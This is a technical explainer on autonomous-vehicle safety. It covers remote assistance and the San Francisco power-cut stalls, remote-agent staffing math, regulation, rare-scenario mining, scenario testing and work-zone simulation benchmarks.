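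The critics' argument is stronger when the car asks what a scene means. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. In Austin, however, the car asked the remote human for the same fact it would have needed to check the answer. The way past the bus was physically clear, so a collision check would have allowed the move.

The vehicle could still give weight to its own evidence. Suppose an ADS is 90% sure that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer this question correctly 99% of the time. Both numbers are invented. The odds that the signals are active start at 9 to 1. After a "No", they fall to

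9 × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.09

which is a probability of about 8%. With the earlier penalties of 200 for wrongly going and 10 for wrongly waiting, the car should move only if that probability is below

10 / (200 + 10) ≈ 4.8%

The car should therefore stay put and ask a second agent. If it had initially been less than about 83% sure, it would have passed the bus after a single "No".

A second "No" would lower the probability from 8% to under 0.1% if the two agents' errors were independent. But two people looking at the same blurred image may make the same mistake, so the car should also send a better view, perhaps an enlarged image of the stop arm.

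A developer can't just make the vehicle reject more advice, because it would also reject good suggestions and stay stuck. After a Waymo braked and hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent contacted the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move from the traffic lane to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries. A sensible design would let the car readily accept help with leaving a live lane slowly, but require stronger evidence before it passed a school bus.

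The NTSB is also investigating other cases in which Waymos passed Austin school buses, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Another happened on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

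### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns to go, but sometimes a car requested a remote agent's confirmation that it could proceed. Waymo says it set up these confirmations early in its deployment, out of caution.

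In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals were already out at noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than usual. Cars waited at dark junctions for answers, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides.

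The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. The commission's definition covers stops in which the vehicle can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says its count may include some cars that were stuck in traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on autonomously. In the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve the car. Some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

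The commission also asked how long the stoppages lasted. Waymo gave no waiting times and described the agents' response times only as "longer than typical". Each recorded stop lasted at least two minutes, so together the stops lasted at least 53 vehicle-hours. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo again declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times for police and fire crews between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The hotline is separate from the queue of cars waiting for agents, but Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had slowed both.

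A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who called the hotline about that car was still on hold ten minutes later. Stalled Waymos also blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

The city received 42 separate reports of incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes this is an undercount, because staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Hundreds of cars may still have had to park or return to their depots through the same dark junctions.

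Waymo's explanation is that requests came in faster than the agents could handle them. Lost connections may have contributed, since the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Before Waymo published its account, Smith had suggested that the cars may have rejected everything the agents proposed, or that Waymo may have managed the queue badly.

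Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure, according to Fortune (2025). The timing partly supports this, because Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge to take some cars off the road. But the software also contributed, because it generated confirmation requests at a rate that suited a much smaller fleet. The hotline had also failed in an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when city dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

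### Why staffing for average demand fails

Waymo hasn't published how many agents were on duty that evening or how long each answer took, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request. Together they clear 140 requests a minute. If all 829 cars are on the road and each asks for confirmation every four minutes, the cars send

829 / 4 ≈ 207 requests a minute

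The backlog then grows by about 67 requests a minute.

Growth slows after that, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. If each car drives for four minutes after every answer, the queue stops growing when 140 × 4 = 560 cars are driving. The other 269, about a third of the fleet, are standing at junctions. Each request now takes

269 / 140 ≈ 1.9 minutes

from question to answer, nearly four times as long as the 30 seconds an agent needs.

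The wait depends heavily on how many agents are free. Waymo's agents serve all its cities, so suppose only 35 of the 70 are available for San Francisco. They clear 70 requests a minute, which keeps only 280 cars moving. The other 549 are waiting, and each request takes about 7.8 minutes, four times as long as with all 70 agents.

A real queue could be worse, because stalled cars block one another. Smith notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were stuck behind other robotaxis. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a car that can't move until the one in front of it does. Smith suggests treating the cars as parts of one system, so that agents can free them in a useful order.

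Planning for average demand would not have prepared the company for this. Suppose that on an ordinary day each of the 829 cars requests help every 20 minutes, for unrelated reasons. That makes about 41 requests a minute. When requests are independent, the number per minute typically varies by about the square root of the average, here about 6. A minute with 60 requests would be rare, and having enough agents to handle 140 would seem excessive. But if a power cut made every car request help five times as often, there would be more than 200 requests a minute, which nobody could predict from the variation between ordinary minutes.

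A larger fleet needs less spare capacity per car because independent requests even out in a larger group. To cover a peak three standard deviations above the average, the 829-car fleet needs about 47% more capacity than the average requires, while a fleet ten times as large needs only about 15% more. A company can therefore cut its spare capacity per car as it grows and still answer quickly on ordinary days. This makes it harder to notice that the fleet has less in reserve per car for an event that affects every car at once.

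Handling 207 requests a minute would take 104 agents, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. Reducing requests is cheaper. If each car asked for help once every eight minutes, the fleet would send about 104 requests a minute and the 70 agents could keep up.

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there "don't even need to reach out" to a remote human at dark signals, according to its director of product management, quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Staff also get an internal alert when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. The drawback is that the cars lose a check at junctions like those where police officers directed traffic by hand during the power cut, so a car that no longer asks has to notice the officer itself.

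Marking blackouts won't help when something else, such as a flood or a large crowd, makes many cars request help at once. Waymos were again involved in gridlock during San Francisco's celebrations on 4 July 2026, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

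### Rules on remote staff

California has already adopted some rules, which the California DMV announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the rules set licence and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants and require companies to report more about immobilised vehicles. The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it.

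Companies must now respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*. That would be a big improvement on the 53-minute call during the power cut. But the rule doesn't cover a car's own requests for help, so a car could still wait much longer for an agent.

In February 2026, San Francisco asked the utilities commission to require companies to have emergency plans and test them in exercises with the city, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. The city also wants the number, length and location of stoppages to be public. Waymo had told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current rulemaking, and Waymo wanted to keep its regular stoppage reports confidential. The city has a strong case for disclosure, because it can't plan ambulance routes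 around stalled cars without knowing where they tend to stall and for how long.

At the federal level, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Two other proposals were already before Congress by the end of July 2026:

- **The BUILD America 250 Act** would require remote assistants and remote drivers for driverless lorries to be in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May, as Holland & Knight (2026) report. Its autonomous-vehicle rules cover commercial vehicles that operate between states, so they probably wouldn't affect Waymo's agents in the Philippines.
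- **The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act**, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July, would set national standards to keep autonomous vehicles from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

A Washington, DC, bill revised in November 2026 would let the city's regulator set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, limit operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026).

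A fixed ratio of agents to cars would be easy to enforce but could give false reassurance. In the queue example, a third of the cars still wait even with one agent for every 12 cars, compared with one for every 43 across Waymo's fleet. Regulators could instead set a maximum wait and require each company to show that it can stay within that limit when every car in a city asks for help at once. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued after the power cut that operators' use of remote assistance needs regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Markey's office wants clear safety benchmarks but proposes no figure for staffing or delay.

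## Collecting rare cases and building scenario libraries

An ADS requests remote assistance when it can't resolve a scene alone or needs confirmation. Developers can collect these scenes, along with others in which the vehicle made a mistake without asking for help, and turn them into training examples and repeatable tests. To find cases that no engineer has thought of, they have to search recordings without knowing exactly what they are looking for.

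### Searching a fleet's recordings

A fleet records far more driving than people can watch, so software picks out moments for review. Simple triggers include hard braking, a near miss and a request to a remote agent. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and brakes hard once every 1,000 miles (an invented rate), engineers get 4,000 clips a week. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 133 hours, which is full-time work for more than three people.

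These triggers miss errors that don't disrupt the drive. A car that drives between two cones into an empty lane may not brake or ask for help. To find such errors, developers can look for disagreement between two systems. One method runs a second version of the software on the car without letting it control the car, and saves the scene when the two versions choose different paths. Another compares what the car detected with what slower software later finds in the whole recording. If the car detected no closure from 100 metres away but passed a dozen cones five seconds later, the comparison reveals the miss. Both methods fail when the two systems make the same mistake, which is more likely if they learned from the same data.

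Engineers can also search video by text description. A neural network that has learned from pictures and their captions turns each clip into a list of numbers *v* and each search phrase into a list *u*. The search ranks clips by

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. A search for "police officer waving cars through a red light" can then find clips that nobody has labelled. But an engineer has to think of the phrase, and a clip of an idle officer at a red light contains nearly the same objects, so it may rank almost as high.

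*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a search that doesn't need a phrase. A language model lists the elements in written descriptions of driving scenes, and software scores each element by its inverse document frequency, which is usually

rarity = ln(*N*/*n*)

where *N* is the number of scenes and *n* the number that contain the element. In a collection of 180,000 scenes, an element found in 60,000 would score 1.1 and one found in only 18 would score 9.2. The researchers ranked scenes this way, checked them by hand and kept 1,000. Scoring elements separately can miss a rare combination of common ones, such as an officer, a green light and a raised palm.

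Crash and incident reports supply cases that a developer's own fleet hasn't encountered. Waymo's filing on its freeway construction-zone incidents, for example, describes two cases other developers can test: a missed ramp-closure sign and a car that drives between cones. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a review of research on rare driving cases, recommends generating scenarios automatically from reports of accidents involving autonomous vehicles. Video helps fill in positions and speeds that a written report leaves out. Austin expects companies to report incidents immediately and keep the video for at least three months, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Driving System-Work Zones Technical Peer Exchange* (2024).

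Ordinary crash data is much more plentiful, and *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites work that turns it into test scenarios. But the data mostly reflects human errors, such as drunk or distracted driving. Developers would hardly have predicted from it that hundreds of robotaxis might wait at dark traffic signals for an answer from remote staff.

In a rural driving project in Ohio, engineers saved data each time the automated driving system (ADS) switched off, and students used machine learning to log the features present, according to TRC Inc., a vehicle-testing company. The project drew no conclusions about causes. To identify causes, engineers also need data from when the system stayed on. If work zones appear in 10% of switch-offs, for example, they are a likely cause only if they make up much less than 10% of the driving.

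### Waymo's long-tail dataset and newer ones

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo combined several of these methods to build a public dataset of rare scenes. Waymo sorted driving logs into 11 categories, mostly with rules that use automatic labels for objects, maps and movements. The construction category includes uniformed people directing traffic and route changes caused by closures. For another category, it used the AI model Gemini to search for unusual objects.

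In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automated search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total. This figure probably understates how much driving is difficult, because the search rules depend on the software's labels. If the software labelled an officer as an ordinary pedestrian, the rule for uniformed people would skip the scene.

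The dataset has 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long and filmed by eight cameras. Xu and colleagues give the total as about 12 hours, but that many segments of that length would add up to about 22 hours. They use 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing.

A recording shows only one way through a scene, so people rate alternatives. For each segment, a rater finds the earliest moment at which the critical event is visible. A model generates up to 64 five-second paths from that moment, software reduces them to about a dozen varied ones, and the rater picks three, including at least one good one. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

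A planner's score depends on how close its path is to a rated one after three and five seconds. At each time, the score from a rated path is

*s* × 0.1^max(*r* − 1, 0)

Here *s* is the rater's score, and *r* is the distance between the two paths divided by the allowed distance, measured sideways or lengthways, whichever ratio is larger. The planner gets the best score from the three rated paths, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4. At 11 m/s or more, the allowed sideways distance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. The allowed lengthways distance is four times as large, and both shrink at lower speeds.

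This scoring method is sensible for a choice between braking and swerving, but it is too lenient for a lane beside cones. At 8.3 m/s, it allows about 1.55 metres of sideways error after five seconds, so a plan could put a car nearly 0.7 metres over the edge of a 3.6-metre lane and still get a full score.

Of the six methods for which Xu and colleagues list detailed reports, Poutine had the highest rating, at 7.99, and the others were rated between 7.54 and 7.78. Poutine's developers trained it directly to raise this rating. AutoVLA's developers trained it to reduce its average displacement error (ADE), and it was rated 7.56, but the two models also learned from different data. Across 19 submissions, lower ADE correlated only weakly with a better rating. These results are over a year old, so newer models have probably surpassed them.

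The *nuReasoning* dataset, built from Motional's recordings, has about five times as many clips and totals about 105 hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each candidate's difficulty from 1 to 10, and human experts reviewed those rated 5 or higher. The experts confirmed 82% of them, so the model raised few false alarms, but this rate doesn't show how many difficult scenes the model rated below 5, because the experts didn't see those.

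Its selection rule could also miss some failures. An unusual object or event counts only if it made the car brake, yield, stop, change lanes or otherwise alter its behaviour. This excludes thousands of harmless cones by the roadside. However, a car that misses a ramp-closure sign and drives on doesn't change its behaviour, so the rule could exclude the kind of failure that Waymo had in Phoenix.

The dataset partly makes up for this by labelling what the car could have done instead. Software rated alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe, and experts agreed with about 76% of the annotations before making corrections. Training on the reasoning labels improved planning even when the model didn't write out its reasoning while driving.

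A smaller dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 nine-second scenarios, including road closures and construction zones. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that researchers collected them over two years. Only 12% are from outside daytime, which leaves about 120 scenarios in total for all types of rare events at those times.

### From a sentence to a test

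A recorded clip can't show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. For that, a developer needs a scenario that responds to the car, and engineers usually write one in three steps:

1. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a car approaches a lane closed with cones while traffic in the open lane is slow".
2. A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges, such as traffic at 8 to 29 m/s and cones 10 to 40 metres apart.
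3. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, so that a simulator or a test-track crew can run it.

The test also needs conditions for passing. If the only one is that the car never crosses the row of cones, a car that stops at the first cone and stays there will pass. A second condition could limit how long the car may block the open lane.

ASAM, a standards organisation based in Germany, publishes two versions of OpenSCENARIO, a format for test scenarios. The XML version lists the road users, their starting positions and the events that trigger each action, such as a van that brakes when the car being tested is 30 metres away. The DSL version is a programming language in which engineers can write ranges and constraints, and software chooses values that satisfy them. A companion format, OpenDRIVE, describes the road.

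The ISO 34500 series covers the process around these files. ISO 34501 defines the vocabulary, and ISO 34502 sets out a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. ISO 34503 covers how to describe an operational design domain, ISO 34504 how to categorise scenarios, and ISO 34505 how to generate test cases. These standards help organisations compare tests, but they don't specify how many scenarios a vehicle must pass.

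Common formats also let organisations share tests. Safety Pool, a database led by the University of Warwick and the data company Deepen AI, lets organisations exchange scenarios, so a small developer can test situations its own few cars have never encountered. But a company's most useful scenarios often come from its own failures, which it has commercial and legal reasons to keep private. Shared scenarios may also need local changes, since a German closure uses different signs and line colours from a Californian one.

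### Testing 1,024 versions of one lane closure

The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly. The table gives four illustrative values for each of five parameters in the lane-closure example.

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Speed of traffic | 8, 15, 22 or 29 m/s |
| Distance between cones | 10, 20, 30 or 40 m |
| Vehicle ahead | None, car, van or lorry |
| Light | Day, dusk, lit night or unlit night |
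| Gaps in the open lane | 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds |

Together they make 4⁵ = 1,024 instances. If a test-track crew needs half an hour for each, the full set takes 512 hours.

Pairwise testing saves most of that time because it requires only that every combination of values for any two parameters appear in at least one test. The five parameters form 10 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, which makes 160 combinations in all. Each test covers 10 of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and a well-known arrangement covers all 160 in exactly 16 tests. The crew would finish in eight hours.

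The saving depends on failures requiring a combination of no more than two particular values, but some require three. By Pal's clearance rule, a car at 8 m/s can change lanes between cones 40 metres apart with its full safety margin, but not between cones 30 metres apart or at any of the higher speeds. Suppose the planner also keeps the car out of any closure it recognises, and misses one only when a lorry ahead hides the arrow board. The car then enters the closed lane only when its speed is 8 m/s, the cones are 40 metres apart and the vehicle ahead is a lorry.

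The full set has 16 instances with all three of these values. But any three parameters have 64 combinations of values, and the 16 pairwise tests can include only a quarter of them. If the developer assigns the values at random, the pairwise set therefore has a one-in-four chance of including this failure. A developer could cover every combination of three values with 64 tests in 32 hours.

The choice of values can matter more than the number of tests. In this example, the gap becomes wide enough at a spacing of about 34 metres. If the engineer had chosen 5, 10, 20 and 30 metres, the car would have passed all 1,024 tests. A developer should therefore include the widest spacing that crews use, even if it exceeds the official limit.

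### Pennsylvania's work-zone tests

Pennsylvania's transport department, PennDOT, led one of the most extensive public efforts to test an ADS on a set of work-zone layouts. The project had a federal grant of $8.4 million, according to PennDOT's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project*. It aimed to learn whether digital maps, radio links and special coatings on cones and road markings would help an autonomous car get through work zones. Carnegie Mellon University provided the car, and Pennsylvania State University provided the test track and a van to map each site.

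The U.S. Department of Transportation reported that by February 2024 the team had tested the car in 16 work-zone scenarios in simulation and on the track. Other project documents give figures from 17 to more than 20, probably because some treat variants as separate scenarios. *Project activity by modality*, on the project's wiki, lists layouts such as shoulder work, a detour, a shift into the opposing lane, a closure near an exit ramp and a closure that moves along the road with the crew.

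*Testing Plan for the Safe Integration of Automated Vehicles into Work Zones* (Beers, Rasbach and Petrie, 2022) sets out the safety framework for moving from one test stage to the next. The car had to complete each layout in simulation before the team tried it on the track. If a layout was chosen for public roads, the car had to complete it on the track before trying it there. To pass a real-world run, the car had to get through safely without manual intervention. A safety driver sat ready to take over, and a second person could stop the car remotely. If engineers changed the system after a stage had begun, they had to repeat the earlier tests.

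The plan called for testing 19 track layouts under every combination of four two-way choices: with or without a detailed map, with or without radio links, with or without coatings, and day or night. That makes 16 conditions per layout, or 304 combinations in total. The team could then measure whether the coatings still help a car that already has a map.

Even if a car completed one faultless run in each combination, its failure rate could still be about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. The conditions were also easier than ordinary driving, because Beers and colleagues specified stationary objects, no other vehicles in the test zone and generally fair weather. Such runs test whether a car can follow a temporary layout, but not whether it can merge into a slow queue before the taper or respond when a worker steps into the road.

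The U.S. Department of Transportation's *PennDOT Tests Safe the Integration of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* describes one round of track tests that covered two of the layouts. In one, the car had to shift across two lanes to get round a closure. In the other, a temporary traffic signal controlled a single lane shared by both directions. The team tested both layouts with and without radio links. It also planned public-road tests on an ordinary road, on a freeway and in a moving work zone.

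*Towards the Safe Operation of Autonomous Vehicles in Work Zones* (Sahu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports testing the system in simulation, on the track and on public roads, across more than 20 scenarios. It presents video demonstrations as evidence that safe and reliable navigation is feasible. The videos show that the car can get through these layouts, but not how often it would fail. The wiki's *Project activity by topic* still lists the vehicle's results as "to be added".

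At night and in bad weather, the project's team couldn't rely on the signs, so it relied more on the detailed map and radio messages. This limits how far the project's results apply elsewhere, because a robotaxi that arrives an hour after a crew puts out cones will often have neither a detailed map of the work zone nor radio messages about it.

### Cases that nobody recorded or imagined

The main objection to scenario libraries is that they contain only what someone recorded or imagined. An Austin official described a crash near a former work zone, where the vehicle tried to avoid a reopened lane as if the work were still going on. A developer could test a car in hundreds of active work zones and still miss this failure, because it happened after the work had ended.

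One reply is to measure how often new kinds of case still appear. A method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind as

*P* ≈ *f*₁/*n*

where *n* is the number of encounters so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose a fleet has passed 20,000 work zones, which engineers have sorted into 600 kinds, and 100 of these have come up only once. The chance that the next one is new is about 0.5%. If the fleet passes 5,000 work zones a week, it will meet a new kind about 25 times a week.

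A falling rate of new kinds of cases is good evidence that the library is covering more of what the fleet meets on the roads it already uses. The rate can rise again when the company enters a new city or crews start using a different kind of barrier. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort the cases and on whether they notice that a case is new. If the software files a traffic break under "police car ahead", the count of new kinds doesn't change. The rate also doesn't measure how dangerous the missing cases are.

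Even if none of the latest 20,000 encounters was of a new kind, the true rate of new kinds could still be 0.015%, or about one every nine days for this fleet.

The other approach is to generate cases automatically. Software can run a few versions of a scenario, find those in which the car nearly fails, and then try similar versions. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) applies this kind of search to scenarios based on crashes. In the lane-closure example, such a search could find the 34-metre threshold without anyone choosing that value. But it can't test the effect of police tape unless the scenario includes a setting for it.

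Some systems add variety to scenes that a person has designed. For WZPlanner, Sahu and colleagues built 76 simulated work-zone scenarios from transport authorities' designs. An operator places the cones and barriers, marks the lane edges and drives through once, and software then records training images in different light and weather. For testing, the researchers replay each scenario in clear weather, fog and storm, which gives 228 routes. Changing the weather tests the car's vision much more thoroughly but doesn't add new work-zone scenarios.

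*OpenLongTail* (2026) uses synthetic camera footage of rare scenes to train driving models. Two of the versions it tested had no collisions in work zones but collided in 12.5% of events at complex intersections. That rate could be one collision in eight events, so the groups of events may have been too small to reveal a modest failure rate.

Other systems can add new elements to scenarios. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* describes ChatScene, which uses knowledge of traffic rules and the causes of accidents to generate dangerous situations. A system like this could generate a scene with tape across a junction even if no recording contains one. It could also produce thousands of scenes that never occur, and someone has to decide what the car should do in each scene before using it as a test.

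A developer could test such a generator against the new kinds of case its own fleet encounters on the road. Each month, engineers would count how many of these the generator had already produced. If it had produced 30 out of 40, the other 10 would show what its designers had left out.

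## Testing in simulation

A simulator gives an ADS artificial sensor data or a list of object positions, moves the simulated car as the ADS directs, and repeats the cycle many times a second. This lets developers test dangerous scenes without putting anyone at risk.

Work zones and traffic directors are unusually hard to simulate. Small details in the sensor data matter, since a car may have to read a sign 32 pixels wide or recognise that an arrow board is between flashes. If the simulator draws every sign sharply and keeps every lamp lit, the car can pass a test that it would fail on the road. The simulator must also place cones to well within a metre of their correct positions, and it needs two versions of the road: the actual road with the closure and the outdated version in the car's map.

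Simulated people also have to react to the car. If it creeps forward at a junction, a real officer may raise a palm, wave harder or walk towards it.

### Four kinds of simulator

The simplest method, log replay, plays back a recorded drive while new software controls the car. A traffic officer's gestures are real, but the people and vehicles in the recording can't react to what the new software does. If the car stops where the original driver kept going, the recorded vehicle behind can drive through it.

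In a hand-built world, engineers place the roads, cones and people themselves, as they did for the simulated scenarios in WorkIng and WZPlanner. They can change anything they have modelled, including how an officer responds to the car, but the test contains only the objects and behaviour they have built. Waabi, which sells an alternative, says building worlds by hand is slow and expensive and lacks realism.

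Reconstruction turns recorded video or lidar into a three-dimensional scene. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents surfaces as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs, which software can draw from a new viewpoint. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, shifted the car off its recorded path, generated a suitable recovery manoeuvre and rendered what the cameras would have recorded. Training on these scenes together with real ones improved all three types of planner they tested. But a reconstruction has gaps wherever the original cameras had no view, such as behind a digger.

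A learned world model is a neural network that generates the next moments of sensor data from the previous ones and the car's actions. It can fill in those gaps or invent a whole scene, but its output may be wrong. Most recordings show careful driving, so the model has few examples of what happens after a car enters a closed lane, and it might generate cones that move aside.

| Simulator | What engineers can vary | Main weakness |
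|---|---|---|
| Log replay | The software under test | Nobody reacts to the car |
| Hand-built world | Anything they have modelled | Lacks whatever nobody built |
| Reconstruction | The car's path near the recorded route, and some objects | Poor images far from that route |
| World model | Route, weather, layout, objects and events | Generated objects and behaviour may be wrong |

### From dashcam video to a driving log

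*Dash2Sim* builds simulations from ordinary dashcam video, which covers many more cities than any robotaxi fleet. Its software turned 4,244 of ROADWork's 4,375 videos into driving logs, which record the positions, in metres, of the car, other road users and objects at each moment. The logs cover 724.5 km of driving in 17 US cities.

The main difficulty is that a single moving camera can't measure size. A half-size model of a street, filmed at half the speed, would produce the same video as the real street. The software finds the scale and builds the log in five steps:

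1. It finds street-level photographs with known positions near the dashcam's approximate location.
2. It matches distinctive points in the photographs and the video, which gives the scale of the scene and the camera's path through it.
3. It estimates the distance to each visible surface by combining a neural network's estimate with comparisons between video frames.
4. It detects cones, signs, vehicles and people, follows them through the video and draws three-dimensional boxes around them.
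5. It places everything on a map from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain, and converts the result for nuPlan, a simulator that tests planners.

The researchers checked the first two steps on a few nuScenes recordings, which include the car's true position. With the photographs, the software reconstructed every scene at almost exactly the right scale, and its estimates of the car's movement were typically off by about 10 cm. Without the photographs, it failed on more than half the scenes and got the scale of the rest wrong by a factor of about 1.6.

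However, a whole scene could be 3 to 9 metres from its true place on the map. That is up to two and a half lanes, so the cones could appear to close the wrong lane.

### Scoring planners in the recovered work zones

The researchers looked for logs accurate enough for testing by replaying each human driver's path in nuPlan and scoring it as if a planner had chosen it. All the drivers had driven without incident, so a low score suggested an error in the log or the map. The 2,201 scenes that scored above 90 out of 100 became the ROADWork4D-CL benchmark, with 1,689 for training and 512 for testing.

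This filter can also reject accurate logs. NuPlan deducts points for hard braking and for driving against the mapped direction of a lane, even if cones or a flagger directed the driver into that lane. Nearly half the logs failed, so the benchmark probably has too few of the manoeuvres that make work zones difficult.

Each test lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives the map and the positions of objects directly, so the test can't reveal a failure to detect a cone. The score accounts for collisions, progress, comfort and whether the vehicle stays in the drivable area, among other measures. Under nuPlan's rules, a serious failure, such as leaving the drivable area or barely moving, can reduce the score to zero.

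The map shows a coned-off lane as open, so the researchers counted only the lanes the human driver had used as drivable. This penalises a planner that goes behind the cones, but also one that picks a different open lane. They therefore also scored each planner with all mapped lanes counted as drivable. In the simulations reported in the table, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements.

| Planner | Score | Runs with a collision | Runs leaving the drivable area | Score with all lanes allowed |
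|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, learned | 17.7 | 4.3% | 18.0% | 22.9 |
| Diffusion Planner, learned | 24.0 | 51.8% | 30.9% | 30.9 |
| Pluto, learned | 32.7 | 10.5% | 23.4% | 43.0 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 53.0 | 2.2% | 27.3% | 57.4 |
| Pluto, learned with safety rules | 57.5 | 4.7% | 17.8% | 68.8 |

The version of Pluto with safety rules left the drivable area in 17.8% of runs under the strict definition, but in 1.2% when all lanes counted. So in about one run in six, it stayed on the mapped road but left the lanes the human had used. Some of the lanes it entered were presumably closed and others open, and the scores don't distinguish between them.

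Temporary layouts caused more trouble than traffic. When the researchers removed everything that moved, most scores rose only slightly, and Diffusion Planner still collided in 35.7% of runs.

### A cautious planner that barely advanced

PlanTF trained on a million nuPlan scenarios but not on these work zones. It rarely hit anything, but its progress score was only 30 out of 100, so its low collision rate is weak evidence that it could drive through the work zones.

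The training data alone doesn't explain this caution, because Diffusion Planner was trained on the same number of nuPlan scenarios and collided in over half its runs. PDM-Closed also made little progress, because it can't change lanes. In a scene from Charlotte where it had to enter the opposing lane to pass a boom lift, it stopped behind the cones.

The researchers then trained PlanTF on work zones from one city, added more cities in stages, and tested each version in all 17 cities. Training on one city greatly increased the car's progress, but the car also left the drivable area more often. Adding the other cities reduced these failures by 16.2%. If that is a relative reduction, 30 failures would fall to about 25.

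Even after training on all 17 cities, PlanTF was worse than the untrained version at avoiding collisions and staying in the drivable area. But it moved much more, and its overall score rose to nearly 24, the score of the untrained Diffusion Planner. Training on more cities clearly helped, but PlanTF was still far behind the planners with hand-written rules.

The benchmark also has a version in which other vehicles react to the car. Each one follows the intelligent driver model, which sets its acceleration to

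*A*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*g*/*s*)²]

Here *A* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the vehicle's speed, *v*₀ its preferred speed and *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead. The desired gap *g* grows with speed and with how quickly the vehicle is approaching the one ahead. Diffusion Planner's collision rate fell from 51.8% to 39.1% in this version, so some of its earlier collisions probably happened only because replayed vehicles couldn't brake.

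These simulated drivers react only to the vehicle in front. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out "flagger compliance", so a driver at the head of a queue would ignore a STOP paddle. The autonomous vehicle also can't use other drivers' reactions to work out whom the flagger is stopping.

### Predicting a path and driving it

ROADWork4D-CL is a closed-loop test, in which the planner's actions determine where the car is next. An open-loop test compares the planned path with the one a human drove, then starts again from the human's next position. Suppose a planner drifts 0.3 metres to the right every second. The error never exceeds 0.3 metres in an open-loop test that resets the car each second, but in a closed-loop test it can reach 0.9 metres after three seconds, enough to put a centred car over the edge of its lane.

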